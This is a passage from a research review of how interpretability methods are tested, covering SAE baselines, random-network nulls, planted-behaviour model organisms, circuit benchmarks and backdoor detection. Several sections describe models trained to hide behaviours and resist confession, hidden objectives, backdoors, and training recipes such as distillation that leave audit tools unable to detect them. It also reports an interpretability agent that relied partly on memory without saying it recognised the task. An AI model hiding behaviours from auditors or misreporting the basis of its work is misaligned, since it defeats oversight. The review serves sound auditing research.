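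The synthetic part of the audit is somewhat circular. Chanin co-designed SynthSAEBench, and part of the case for its realism is that it reproduces results from SAEBench, the suite it is then used to evaluate. The result for SCR also changed with the generator's settings. At $N = 10$, SCR's correlation with the truth was 0.90 when features varied more in strength and −0.10 when they were active more often. Each figure comes from only five trained SAEs, and a random ranking of five would reach 0.90 or more about 4% of the time, so some of the difference may be chance. Either way, a single synthetic model is not enough to show that a metric is good or bad.

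The results from Gemma-2-2B don't depend on a generator, but they assume that training improves an SAE's features, which the reconstruction experiments give some reason to doubt. Even without this assumption, TPP's score cannot track quality both at $N = 10$, where it rose during training, and at $N = 50$ and above, where it fell.

### Partly random SAEs on real activations

Korznikov and colleagues tested the metrics with trivial baselines by training ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, alongside versions in which part of the SAE stayed random. They froze the decoder's directions at their random starting values in one version and the encoder's weights in another. In a third, each decoder direction could move, but its cosine similarity with its starting direction had to stay at 0.8 or more. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents in the middle of Gemma-2-2B.

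| SAE | Explained variance | Accuracy at recognising a concept from one latent | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The causal editing test changes latents so that the model outputs, for example, that Paris is in Japan, and checks that its other outputs about Paris stay the same. The random decoder's explained variance of 0.43 is about what would be expected by chance, since the earlier formula gives 0.41 for the closest 160 of 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions.

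Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. Their main comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, but no single baseline matched the trained SAEs on every measure. Across two models and three layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of concept recognition and 20 of 30 comparisons of causal editing.

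Two of the baselines also handicap an SAE less than they appear to. Recognising a concept depends only on when latents are active, which the encoder determines. In the audit, shuffling a trained SAE's decoder left its probing and interpretability scores unchanged, which confirmed this. So the random encoder is the relevant control for these measures, and a random decoder is a weak one.

The decoder kept near its random start can still learn a good deal. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of about 0.6 with a feature selected during training, whereas a random direction in 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that such a decoder has almost no chance of coming within the 0.8 limit of any given feature, but partial alignment may be enough for a good score. Partial alignment may also explain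 why this version scored nearly as well as the trained SAE on interpretability, where one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict which texts activate it. Its average accuracy was 0.88, against 0.90 for the trained SAE. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

The baselines do show that random or partly random SAEs can score well above zero on some metrics. In the audit, an SAE with entirely random weights identified concepts from five latents with an accuracy of 0.74, against 0.86 for a trained one. If guessing scores 0.5, the random SAE's advantage over guessing was about two thirds of the trained one's. On Llama-3-8B, one of the partly random SAEs failed completely, with an explained variance of zero, but still scored 0.485 for causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained version. This is probably because the score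 averages success at changing the intended fact and at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing gets about half the marks.

Partly random versions of TopK were also competitive. Korznikov and colleagues are wrong to infer from this that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artifact of the simple setup. If these measures don't show whether an SAE has found true features, they can't show that TopK failed to find them in a language model.

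### Random networks as null data

Researchers can also randomise the network an SAE is supposed to explain, rather than the SAE itself. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any explanation of what it has learned must be false. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain scan of a dead fish, collects cases in which standard methods produced such explanations. Maps of which pixels matter to an image classifier can still look plausible after its weights are randomised. Probes recover information from random networks with surprising accuracy, and Heap and others found apparently interpretable SAE features in randomly initialised transformers. Methods for finding circuits have produced similar results.

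The paper proposes a hypothesis test. Researchers apply a method to the trained network and compute a score $T_{\text{obs}}$, such as a probe's accuracy. They then repeat the whole analysis on $B$ randomised copies of the network, giving scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$, and compute

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

If three of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, then $\hat{p} = 4/101 \approx 0.04$. Twenty random networks are enough to get $\hat{p}$ below 0.05 if none of them reaches the trained network's score.

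The paper tests probes this way, using 100 random networks per task. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did. A third experiment used the language model Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. It randomised the later layers but kept the trained *embeddings*, the vectors that represent each token (a word or piece of a word) at the input. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained network's final layers did significantly better than the random ones.

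The test's weakness is that a random network still carries real structure from its inputs. Even with random embeddings, each token gets its own vector, so the average over a review contains information about which words are in it. A probe can learn that the vector for "terrible" goes with bad reviews. The probe's accuracy is real, because the random network's activations do contain information about sentiment, but it would be false to claim that the network learned to work out sentiment. Resting brain scans had a similar limitation, since they were suitable null data for comparing two random groups but not always for testing a single group.

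A latent that responds to words about deadlines in a random transformer may describe the text correctly. Finding one shows that interpretable latents are not evidence of learned computation, but it doesn't show that the SAE invented a pattern. The paper makes the same point about parts of speech, and argues that what matters is how much the trained network adds to the random one. A trained network that fails the test may still add something. On film reviews, the later layers of BERT showed a clear upward trend relative to the random networks, but it did not reach significance.

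The choice of null model depends on the claim being tested. Keeping the embeddings and randomising the later layers, as in the experiment on places, tests whether those layers add anything. A partly trained network can show whether a finding depends on the later stages of training. Shuffling the labels tests whether a probe could have reached its accuracy by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies its test only to probes. The test would take more computing time for SAEs, because each random network needs a newly trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one graphics processor to train each SAE, so 20 random networks would take about ten days on the same hardware.

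An explanation that passed the test might still not be the only one that fits. The paper gives the example of a network that copies its input to two places, A and B, and outputs 1 if either copy is 1. Either copy produces the right output when the other is switched off, so a circuit containing only A and one containing only B both look complete. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 distinguishes the two, because the network's output changes but the circuit with only B predicts no change. SAEs have a similar problem, which repeating the training can reveal without any ground truth. The SAEBench audit cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features.

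## Language models with a planted behaviour as test cases

Researchers can use model organisms, which are models with a planted behaviour, to test whether a method finds something that is there. Randomised networks don't allow this test. Success on a model organism is weak evidence that a method will work on other models unless the planted behaviour is about as easy to find as one learned through ordinary training. Recent experiments suggest that the usual planting methods often make a behaviour easier to find but can also make it harder.

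### Different planting methods in AuditBench

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by *narrow fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on data about that single behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some of the models in their AuditBench collection on sample conversations (*transcripts*) and others on invented documents. They also used two levels of training against confession. At the milder level, the model learns from example answers that reveal nothing. At the stronger level, it also learns to avoid answers that confess.

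Earlier blind auditing games used human teams, but Sheshadri and colleagues used an *investigator agent*, a language model that questions the target and may use an extra tool. The agent then makes ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and another language model checks whether any of them describes it.

The agent's average success rate across tools was 51.3% on models trained on documents with the milder concealment training, but only 22.2% on models trained on transcripts with the stronger concealment training, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Tools that read or alter activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the first group but lowered it by 3.8 percentage points on the second, so a researcher who had only the first group would have concluded that looking inside the model helps.

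Planting a behaviour can create a benchmark artifact, as the *text completion* tool shows. This tool drops the chat format and has the model continue raw text. With a helper program supplying varied openings, it led the agent to the behaviour in 86.6% of investigations of the first group. Those models had been trained on 40,000 documents about their own behaviour, so continuing a document comes close to reproducing the training data. A model that acquired a behaviour in ordinary training would probably not have been trained on thousands of documents describing it.

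AuditBench can't show how much of the gap comes from planting alone, because its models also differ in how often they display the behaviour and how readily they confess. Sheshadri and colleagues also developed their tools on 12 models that all had the milder concealment training, so the tools may work better on such models. The results also depend on the agent's skill. For a model that cheats on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding.

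### Traces of the training topic in unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found a more direct sign that planting leaves unusual evidence. They ran the same text $x$ through a model before and after fine-tuning and subtracted the activations at each position $j$:

$$\delta_j(x) = h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x).$$

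They then averaged this *activation difference* over 10,000 random texts unrelated to the planted behaviour, separately for each of the first five tokens.

Suppose the difference on each text is a constant shift plus changes specific to that text. If these changes are independent and average to zero, averaging over 10,000 texts shrinks them to about a hundredth of their typical size but leaves the constant shift unchanged. A behaviour that alters activations in only one text in a thousand would contribute a thousandth of its effect to the average. The method therefore works best when fine-tuning has changed how the model processes all text.

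The team tested 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from documents, six had trained on harmful advice, six played a guessing game about a secret word, and one had learned to prefer cats from sequences of numbers. They converted each average difference into words and also used it for steering. For the cat model, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and steering added a cat to a joke about a barista and a physicist. Depending on the model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words related to the training topic.

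An investigator agent with this information identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of the models with five questions and in 82% with none. The best agent without the activation differences identified it in 39%, with 50 questions. This test was lenient, since naming the topic of the false facts was enough. The agent with the differences gave a detailed and mostly correct description for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without them.

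Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can predict the documents better by leaning towards cakes all the time. To test this, they removed the average difference $\bar\delta$ from the tuned model by resetting the activations along that one direction to their original values:

$$\tilde{h} = h^{\text{tuned}} - \frac{(h^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{original}})\cdot\bar\delta}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}\,\bar\delta.$$

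All three tested models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two of them became better at predicting general text, as expected if the shift were overfitting. The third became slightly worse at this, but replacing its activations along other directions disrupted it about as much.

Chat training, which uses very varied data to turn a text predictor into an assistant, left little or no readable trace. This is the study's closest comparison between planted behaviours and ordinary training, and it suggests that narrow fine-tuning is unusually easy to read. But chat training doesn't give a model one hidden behaviour, so there was no single topic to find.

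If uniform data cause the trace, mixing in other data should weaken it. The team kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and added general web text. Adding 4,000 texts reduced the traces substantially, and with 40,000 the agent could no longer reliably identify the topic. For one model, however, the smallest addition also weakened the false belief. A planted behaviour can become harder to find just because it is weaker, so a fair comparison has to hold its strength constant.

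### One behaviour planted in seven ways

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless quirks in two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B: a set of false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in any military context.

They used seven training recipes. Three trained a finished model, one on transcripts, one on documents and one by *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Three more repeated these with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in. For the seventh, *integrated DPO*, they worked the quirk into part of the preference data from OLMo's original training and repeated that stage. This is meant to approximate a model whose ordinary training data happened to encourage the quirk.

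They adjusted the amount of training until each quirk appeared at about the same rate under every recipe. In OLMo, the false baking facts appeared in about 30% of relevant answers, the Italian preference in about 12% and submarines in about 77%. Repeated runs and variants brought the total to 61 models.

The team then applied four methods to activation differences: an *activation oracle*, steering, the logit lens and the *Jacobian lens*. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The Jacobian lens is a version of the logit lens that corrects for how representations change from layer to layer.

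The table gives the logit lens results for the submarine quirk in OLMo. The score is the average probability the lens assigned to words related to the quirk, taken from the best of three layers.

| Training recipe | Military answers that mention submarines | Logit lens score |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 75.2% | 0.687 |
| Transcripts, mixed | 76.6% | 0.162 |
| DPO | 74.9% | 0.208 |
| DPO, mixed | 77.5% | 0.095 |
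| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.034 |

The model that mentioned submarines most often had the lowest score, about a twentieth of the highest. With activation oracles and steering, integrated models were generally the hardest or second hardest to read for every quirk in both base models. The one exception with the logit lens was Italian food, but the integrated model's score there came from a layer where no score for that quirk exceeded the noise. The other recipes had no consistent order, so a researcher can't simply correct for an "easy" recipe.

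The difference between DPO and ordinary fine-tuning may help to explain why some quirks are hard to read. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of each training answer. DPO increases the difference

$$\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)},$$

where $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are the model before and during training, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the preferred and rejected answers. Suppose a constant leaning towards military vocabulary makes both answers 1.5 times as likely. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards this, but in DPO the two terms cancel. The model gains only from changes that separate the answers, such as the mention of a submarine. This would reduce the kind of overfitting that Minder and colleagues found, though neither team tested the explanation.

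Quirks were even harder to identify in distilled models. In *distillation*, a "student" model learns from a "teacher" model's answers. Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 students, each from a different base model than its teacher, and again matched how often the quirk appeared. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 41.1% of cases for the original models but only 16.3% for their students. The score depended on how the teacher was trained.

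| Models | Activation oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO models | 10.8% |
| Students of transcript-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of DPO-trained teachers | 5.6% |

The lowest figure is close to the noise level. When the researchers scored models for quirks the models did not have, accuracy reached 6.4% at one layer and was zero at another.

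Szablewski and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning data often have an unnatural style, which the methods detect along with the quirk. A student learns from the teacher's ordinary answers, so it may never pick up that style. But distillation doesn't always hide a quirk. When the teacher had no quirk of its own and was only following an instruction to display one, the quirk was relatively easy to detect in its students. Some of those students also showed the quirk more often in unrelated answers, which may have helped the methods.

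In eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing in unrelated data lowered accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times, whereas Minder and colleagues had reported a reliable effect. One possible reason for the difference is that Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the quirk constant. They also tested more kinds of training, and some of their added data contained many duplicates.

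Submarine models were also harder to read when trained on newly generated examples than when trained on examples adapted from an existing dataset. Changing the order of the training data had little effect, so the differences between recipes are unlikely to be random variation between runs. That check covered only the baking quirk, which was hard to read under most recipes. All the models were small and their quirks harmless, so the size of these effects in a large model with a dangerous behaviour is unknown.

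### Damage from fine-tuning

On this evidence, the most realistic models seem to be the hardest to interpret. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) complicate that conclusion in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, arguing that fine-tuning can also damage a model, which makes it a poor stand-in for one that people would use.

*The Model Organism Lottery* compared 19 of its OLMo models with the original model on general knowledge (the MMLU test), conversation quality, and whether a judge could tell their written reasoning from the original's. Conversation quality fell most in models trained on transcripts with other data mixed in, which scored 3.79 to 4.15 out of 10, compared with 5.34 for the original. The integrated models stayed close to the original, at 5.16 to 5.59.

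When applied to the finished model alone, the logit lens did better on the less damaged models. Within each quirk, its score had a rank correlation of 0.76 with MMLU and 0.61 with conversation quality. The correlation with MMLU was only 0.16 for the logit lens on activation differences, and slightly negative for activation oracles.

The correlation of 0.76 is weak evidence that damage hides a behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that it mostly reflects a difference between two groups, since models trained with DPO had higher MMLU and logit lens scores than the rest. Something about DPO other than reduced damage could therefore explain the correlation. The logit lens scores were also tiny. In the best submarine model, the lens gave quirk-related words a probability of less than 0.1%. In the original study, logit lens scores of this size, taken from the finished model alone, did not exceed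 the noise.

Wang and colleagues also built their own model organisms, which are biased about race, gender or age on medical questions. Across 163 successful models, the relationship between damage and detection had no consistent direction. The Jacobian lens detected more of the bias in race-biased models with better medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49), but less in gender-biased models that were better at conversation (−0.40). Researchers therefore can't assume that a more capable model organism is a harder test.

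### A negative result that may depend on the training

Pando, a benchmark by Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), is the best case for examining whether planting a behaviour can also make methods look too weak. Each of its 720 models makes yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. For example, a model might decide whether to buy a car based on ten fields, such as brand, price and horsepower, of which only one to four affect the decision. Models may not explain their decisions honestly, so Zhong and colleagues trained some to state their true rule, some to state a false one, and some to give only the answer.

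An agent saw ten decisions, with or without the output of an interpretability tool, and tried to work out the rule. A second language model then used the agent's rule to predict 90 further decisions. The table gives the percentage it predicted correctly.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
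| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Gradients measure how strongly the decision would respond to a small change in each field, and *relevance patching* refines the same idea. These two helped, while the last three did little or nothing. Zhong and colleagues traced the difference to what the tools measure. Whether a field mattered to the decision accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores but only 2% of the variation in the logit lens's scores, which depended mainly on which field was being scored.

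Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the task is artificial but argue, as SynthSAEBench does, that a method that fails an easy test is unlikely to pass a harder one. The argument depends on the test being easy, but the models' training may have made the rule harder to read.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 80 of the car-buying models that gave no explanation. The released models, which had trained on 100,000 one-word answers, scored 47% on a scale where 100% means a judge could not tell a model's reasoning from the original model's. Wang and colleagues retrained the original model on the same rules with DPO until it followed each rule at least 95% of the time. The retrained models averaged 84% to 93% on that scale, depending on the complexity of the rule.

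In one of the 80 models, the decision depended on brand, price and number of seats. Using the logit lens and shown the same ten decisions both times, the agent correctly predicted 56% of the released model's decisions and 76% of the retrained model's. Words for the brand were scattered through the lens's output for the released model, but for the retrained model "BMW" ranked near the top in most cases where the car was a BMW and the answer was no. In four of five runs on the retrained model, the agent found a rule that included the brand, whereas on the released model it had usually found one based on price alone. For this model, the logit lens's failure was at least partly an artifact of the training.

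Across all 80 models, the logit lens tended to improve most where retraining had restored the most general knowledge and conversational ability. Changes in the damage measures explained 25% of the variation in how much its accuracy changed, beyond what rule complexity explained. Most other tools showed no clear relationship. Circuit tracing showed one, but it depended on a few models.

This analysis compares models that improved more with models that improved less. It doesn't show that the logit lens would beat the agent without a tool across a retrained Pando, so the original negative result may still hold on average. But it does mean we can't assume that an artificial model is always the easier case.

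Comparing each model with its retrained version also avoids a confound that Wang and colleagues found in their first analysis. Released models with better general abilities seemed easier to investigate with almost every tool. They also seemed easier for the agent without a tool, which saw only ten decisions and could not have benefited from the model's other abilities. The correlations arose because simple rules are easier to guess and also do less damage to general abilities when planted. Once the researchers controlled for each rule's simplicity, the correlations disappeared.

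### The missing sample of natural behaviours

None of these teams wants to abandon model organisms, and Minder and colleagues remain optimistic about them if researchers make them harder and more realistic. Like simulators, model organisms let researchers change one thing at a time, in this case how a behaviour is planted, and see how a method's score changes. These studies found the artifacts this way, much as rescaling simulated variables had exposed varsortability in causal discovery.

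Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every method on models from several recipes, including distilled ones, and matching and reporting how often the behaviour appears. Wang and colleagues prefer DPO to ordinary fine-tuning and suggest moving the trained weights partway back towards the original:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{tuned}}.$$

In one age-biased model, setting $q = 0.8$ restored some of the model's medical knowledge and left the bias as frequent as before. At $q = 0.6$, the bias was too rare to count as successfully planted.

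Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour, but Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data without a specific reason, because it made the written reasoning of their medical models less natural in all six comparisons. Mixing also did not reliably remove the traces it was meant to. In the OLMo models that had learned false baking facts from documents, about 23% of the words read from the activation difference were related to the topic without mixing, and 25% with it.

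Choosing between these recommendations would require a standard for how realistic a planted behaviour is. Wang and colleagues judge realism by similarity to the original model, but a behaviour that arises in ordinary training might also change a model's style or abilities. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that nobody knows which of their training methods best matches future models. They also suspect that a behaviour planted by narrow fine-tuning is easier to find than one that emerges more diffusely.

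Researchers have no agreed sample of naturally arising behaviours with confirmed descriptions on which to test that suspicion. They can rank planting methods by difficulty, but they cannot say which level is realistic. Integrated training comes closest to the natural process, but it changes only one late stage. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours planted earlier to be even harder to detect, but they have not yet tested this.

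## What the cases share, where they differ, and what carries over to interpretability

Nobody can yet compare planted behaviours with a sample of natural ones, but researchers can check a testbed for errors that have misled people in other fields. The earlier cases involve six such errors, each with a plausible counterpart in interpretability.

| How the test misled | Case | Check that exposed it | Counterpart in interpretability | Has anyone run the check there? |
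|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator and method share a model | Imaging data simulated with the reconstruction's own forward model | Simulate with a finer grid or another solver | Sparse autoencoders tested on sums of fixed directions | Unknown for activations that are not such sums |
| An incidental statistic gives the answer away | Variance that rises along causal arrows | Sort the variables by variance | Activation size or variability in compiled and circuit-trained transformers | Unknown |
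| The simulator lacks a property that causes errors in real data | Single-cell simulators without differences between donors | Compare with bulk measurements and split untreated samples | Compiled and circuit-trained transformers with one task and no superposition | Partly: one circuit-finding method on eleven tasks |
| Preparation of the data helps the method | MRI images already padded or compressed | Process raw scans in controlled ways | Circuits studied only on prompts from one template | For one attention head |
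| The null is wrong | Brain-scan software that assumed the wrong noise | Analyse resting scans | Probes compared with guessing instead of with random networks | Yes for probes, less thoroughly for other methods |
| Test cases overlap with training | Docking networks tested on familiar proteins | Test on newer, dissimilar proteins | AI agents that rediscover published circuits | Yes, for one circuit |

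Some cases fit more than one row. The brain-scan software used the wrong null, and testing it on Gaussian-smoothed noise was also an inverse crime. Model organisms also belong in the second row, and researchers did run a check on them. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* recovered the training topic from unrelated text.

### Networks trained to contain a known circuit

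Compiled transformers and the circuit-trained ones in InterpBench are the only testbeds with a known mechanism inside a working network. On InterpBench, ACDC, which intervenes on connections to see whether they matter, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which relies on gradients. But Gupta and colleagues noticed that their networks had very small gradients, possibly because the networks were trained until they passed every intervention test. This may have handicapped subnetwork probing, so part of ACDC's lead could be an artifact of the benchmark. Another gradient-based method, which averages gradients over several steps between two inputs, did about as well as ACDC, so small gradients aren't a problem for every method that uses them.

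The test also resembles an inverse crime, because Gupta and colleagues built the networks by swapping activations between inputs and penalising wrong responses, and ACDC also looks for circuits by intervening on activations. They therefore tried other interventions. When they replaced a component's output with its average, only components in the circuit affected the result, but when they replaced it with zeros, components outside the circuit did too. Many researchers consider zeros an unreliable replacement, but Gupta and colleagues accept that the known circuits may not be entirely correct.

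The choice of replacement also affects how researchers score a circuit. They usually measure its *faithfulness* by replacing all signals from outside the circuit and comparing the output with the intact network's. But the replacement changes the inputs to the remaining components, so a circuit can score well because it works well on the altered inputs. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this with pairs of circuits of equal size, which they made by swapping some components of known circuits for others. They then checked which circuit in each pair more often gave the intact network's answer on new prompts.

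When the replacement signals came from other prompts, faithfulness scored the worse circuit higher in 0.7% to 16.3% of pairs on ten InterpBench networks, and in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs on four tasks in ordinary pretrained models. When the replacements were zeros, the rates reached 70% on the InterpBench networks and 53% in the pretrained models. The error is therefore not limited to the testbed. Among circuits that four automatic methods had found in the pretrained models, faithfulness also scored the worse one higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

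These figures don't measure how often faithfulness picks the wrong mechanism. Geng and colleagues measured a circuit's answers after replacing the signals from outside it with signals from other prompts, so the results for replacement with zeros partly reflect a disagreement between the two interventions. When signals from other prompts were used throughout, the wrong choice reduced agreement by an average of only 1 to 4 percentage points in the pretrained models. But with zeros it reduced agreement by about 25 points on two of the four tasks, which is a good reason not to choose a circuit based on only one type of replacement.

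### A baseline like sortnregress for circuits

Sorting variables by variance was enough to match the best scores in causal discovery. A similar baseline for a circuit testbed could rank components by how much their output varies, without checking whether that output affects anything. If component $c$ produces $a_c(x_i)$ on input $x_i$, with average $\bar a_c$ over $n$ inputs, its score is

$$v_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|a_c(x_i) - \bar a_c\|^2.$$

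This should work. In compiled transformers, most weights and activations are zero, so many unused components output nothing. According to Gupta and colleagues, InterpBench's training makes components outside the circuit constant across the task's inputs. If they were exactly constant, their $v_c$ would be zero and the ranking would be perfect, but in practice they might still vary in ways that later layers ignore.

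The test would take four steps:

1. Compute $v_c$ for every component and rank the components from highest to lowest.
2. Compare the ranking with the known circuit, using the *area under the curve* (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen circuit component ranks above a randomly chosen component from outside the circuit, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.
3. Score the published circuit-finding methods on the same networks in the same way.
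4. Repeat the ranking on pretrained models for which researchers have published circuits.

Suppose a baseline ranks a network's twelve components by how active they are, and the four in the circuit come first, second, third and fifth. Of the 32 pairs that match a circuit component with one outside the circuit, 31 are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.97. If the best published method scored 0.95, the benchmark could not show that this method does more than spot active components. The same would be true if the baseline scored within the normal variation of the best method's score. If the baseline scored 0.75, the best method's result would stand, but another method that scored 0.75 would have shown nothing beyond the baseline.

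The fourth step matters because variability can be legitimate evidence, as variance is in causal discovery when all the noise terms have equal variance. In any network, a component that never varies can't carry information about the input. But the testbed network has only one task, so nearly everything that varies may belong to the circuit. In a language model, components outside a given circuit also vary because they are used for other tasks. If the baseline scored 0.97 on the testbed and about 0.5 on pretrained models, its success on the testbed would be an artifact.

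One remedy would be to train each network on several unrelated tasks, which Gupta and colleagues propose for realism. For baselines that use activation size, one could also do the equivalent of changing a variable's units. In a compiled network without normalisation layers, doubling the values that a component writes to its reserved place and halving the weights that read them doubles the component's activation norm without changing the function the network computes.

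It is unknown how these baselines would score on compiled or circuit-trained transformers. Tests on graph neural networks, which make predictions about nodes and the connections between them, have a similar weakness. Benchmarks for methods that explain these predictions often use an artificial graph with a small planted pattern of nodes, and count that pattern as the right explanation. *Distill n' Explain* (Pereira, Nascimento and colleagues, 2023) showed that a method with suitable simple assumptions built in can score very well on the usual benchmarks.

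Faber and others had warned of this problem in 2021. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), they pointed out that just naming a node's nearest neighbours can earn a good score. They also found that a trained network may not use the planted pattern, in which case a correct explanation of the network would be marked wrong. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) reports that even a random node or edge can recover the right explanation in some existing benchmarks. It introduced a generator designed to avoid both problems and found that leading methods failed when the true explanation involved many nodes.

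### Detecting backdoors from weights alone

A ranking by weight change is harder to score on model organisms, because nobody knows which of their weights produce the planted behaviour. Researchers can still test whether weight changes can be used to detect that a model has a planted behaviour. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) did this for *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. It used models from TrojAI, a US government programme that runs detection contests. In most rounds, entrants receive labelled examples of clean and backdoored models and must classify new ones.

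Their detector examines a model's weights without running the model. It subtracts the weights of the common starting model where there is one, selects the 1,000 most informative weights, and fits a logistic regression. In five of six rounds its AUC was between 0.89 and 1.00, and in four of those it beat the best rival or came within 0.02 of it. In the other round, the test models had different triggers from the training models and came from a different distribution. The detector scored 0.52 in that round, while a rival that tried to reconstruct the trigger scored 0.93. An entrant could therefore do very well in most rounds without learning what any backdoor did.

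Poisoning may leave a real trace in the weights, so this does not prove that the five rounds were faulty. In a separate experiment with small image classifiers, Huster and colleagues trained the detector on models with one type of trigger and tested it on models with another. After they sorted the weights by size, so that the arbitrary order of a network's units did not matter, the AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00. But they had trained all these models themselves in much the same way. The detector is also less trivial than sortnregress, because it generally needs about 50 labelled models. A simpler baseline, the average size of the weights, did no better than chance on the round they examined.

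### Circuits that a language model remembers

Researchers now also use language models to do interpretability research, and often test them on circuits that people have already explained. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 and had it reproduce six published analyses. Its explanations looked competitive with the human ones. One of the circuits completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When asked about this circuit without being allowed to run any experiments, Claude listed the individual attention heads and their roles. The agent had not mentioned that it recognised the task, and it had mostly used different terms from the original paper.

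To test whether memory explained the agent's success, the team mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy changed little until the shuffled share passed about 70%, then dropped substantially. The drop means the agent was using the evidence. Accuracy may have stayed stable before that because the agent relied partly on memory or because the real pattern was still visible through the noise.

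The human answers were not fully reliable either, and blind challenges on gene networks had the same problem. Researchers had labelled one attention head in the model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token (a word or word fragment). In 150 samples of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label may describe the head's behaviour on the original prompts better than its general role.

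Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads have the same function, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. They used this to score, from −1 to 1, how well a grouping puts similar heads together. Across five tasks, random groupings averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. An agent can't pass this test by recalling a paper's wording, though it could still recall the paper's groups. The score also doesn't measure whether a description of what the heads do is correct.

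### Blind audits and a competition on robustness

In a 2025 auditing game, Samuel Marks and others trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective. Three teams found it. The game tested whole investigations, including the teams' skill, on a single planted objective, so it could not measure how reliable any one tool was.

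Blind tests can also use unaltered models if the answer is something researchers can measure later. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition of this kind based on olympiad mathematics. Entrants receive a problem and a model that solves it, and predict whether the model will still succeed when the organisers alter the problem, for example by changing its numbers. The organisers have written many of the problems as short programs, so they can generate new variants and calculate the correct answers. The 30 test problems are secret, and entries run without internet access.

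In a trial with one 8-billion-parameter model, a probe on the model's activations predicted robustness with 58% accuracy and a classifier based on the model's confidence reached 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. The design resembles that of CASP because the answer comes from a real system rather than a simulator. But the answer is a fact about the model's behaviour, so an entrant could predict it correctly without knowing how the model solves problems.

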